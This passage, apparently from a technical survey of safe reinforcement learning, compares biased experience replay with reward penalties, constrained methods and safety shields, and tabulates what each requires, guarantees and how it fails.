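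Biased replay saves less work than it seems to, because it needs no cost signal only if the reward already records the harm. The reward does so in both of Szlak and Shamir's grid worlds, with −100 for a loss and −12 for a fall. A designer with such rewards could count every reward of −12 as an accident and set a limit on accidents. Subtracting a penalty from those rewards would take only a few lines of code, and anyone reading them could see how much an accident counts. With biased replay, that amount is D, which depends on the sampling rule, the replay share and the final Q-values.

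Biased replay is therefore most attractive when the designer controls the buffer but not the reward, accidents have already been recorded, and any reasonable degree of caution is acceptable. The table lists what each method requires and offers.

| Method | What the designer specifies | Guarantee | When it applies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased replay | A sampling rule, with the harm already in the reward | In a table, the best policy for the effective environment, with no limit on accidents | After training, if the sampling and replay shares settle | No accident on record, harm missing from the reward, bias too weak or too strong |
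| Changed reward | The size of a penalty | In a table, the best policy for the new reward, with no limit on accidents | After training | Wrong penalty, or one that cancels out as a potential |
| Constraint, known model | Costs, a budget and the transition probabilities | The highest average reward within the average budget | From the first use of the policy | Wrong model, or disasters rare enough to fit the average |
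| Constraint, learned online | Costs and a budget that leaves some room | In a table, with high probability, a final policy within the budget; some methods also bound violations during training | Mostly after training | Early violations, oscillation, no comparable proof for most neural networks |
| Constraint, fixed dataset | Costs, data and a reference policy | Reward and safety at least as good as the reference, up to an error that shrinks with more data | After training, which causes no new accidents | Poor coverage, or an unsafe reference |
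| Shield with a model | Error states and all possible outcomes of each action | No error state, if the learner starts in the safe set | At every step, including training | An outcome missing from the model, no safe action available, lost reward |
| Shield with a learned predictor | Examples of failures and a required level of safety | None on the number of accidents | At every step, once the predictor is good enough | Missed dangers, false alarms, unfamiliar conditions |
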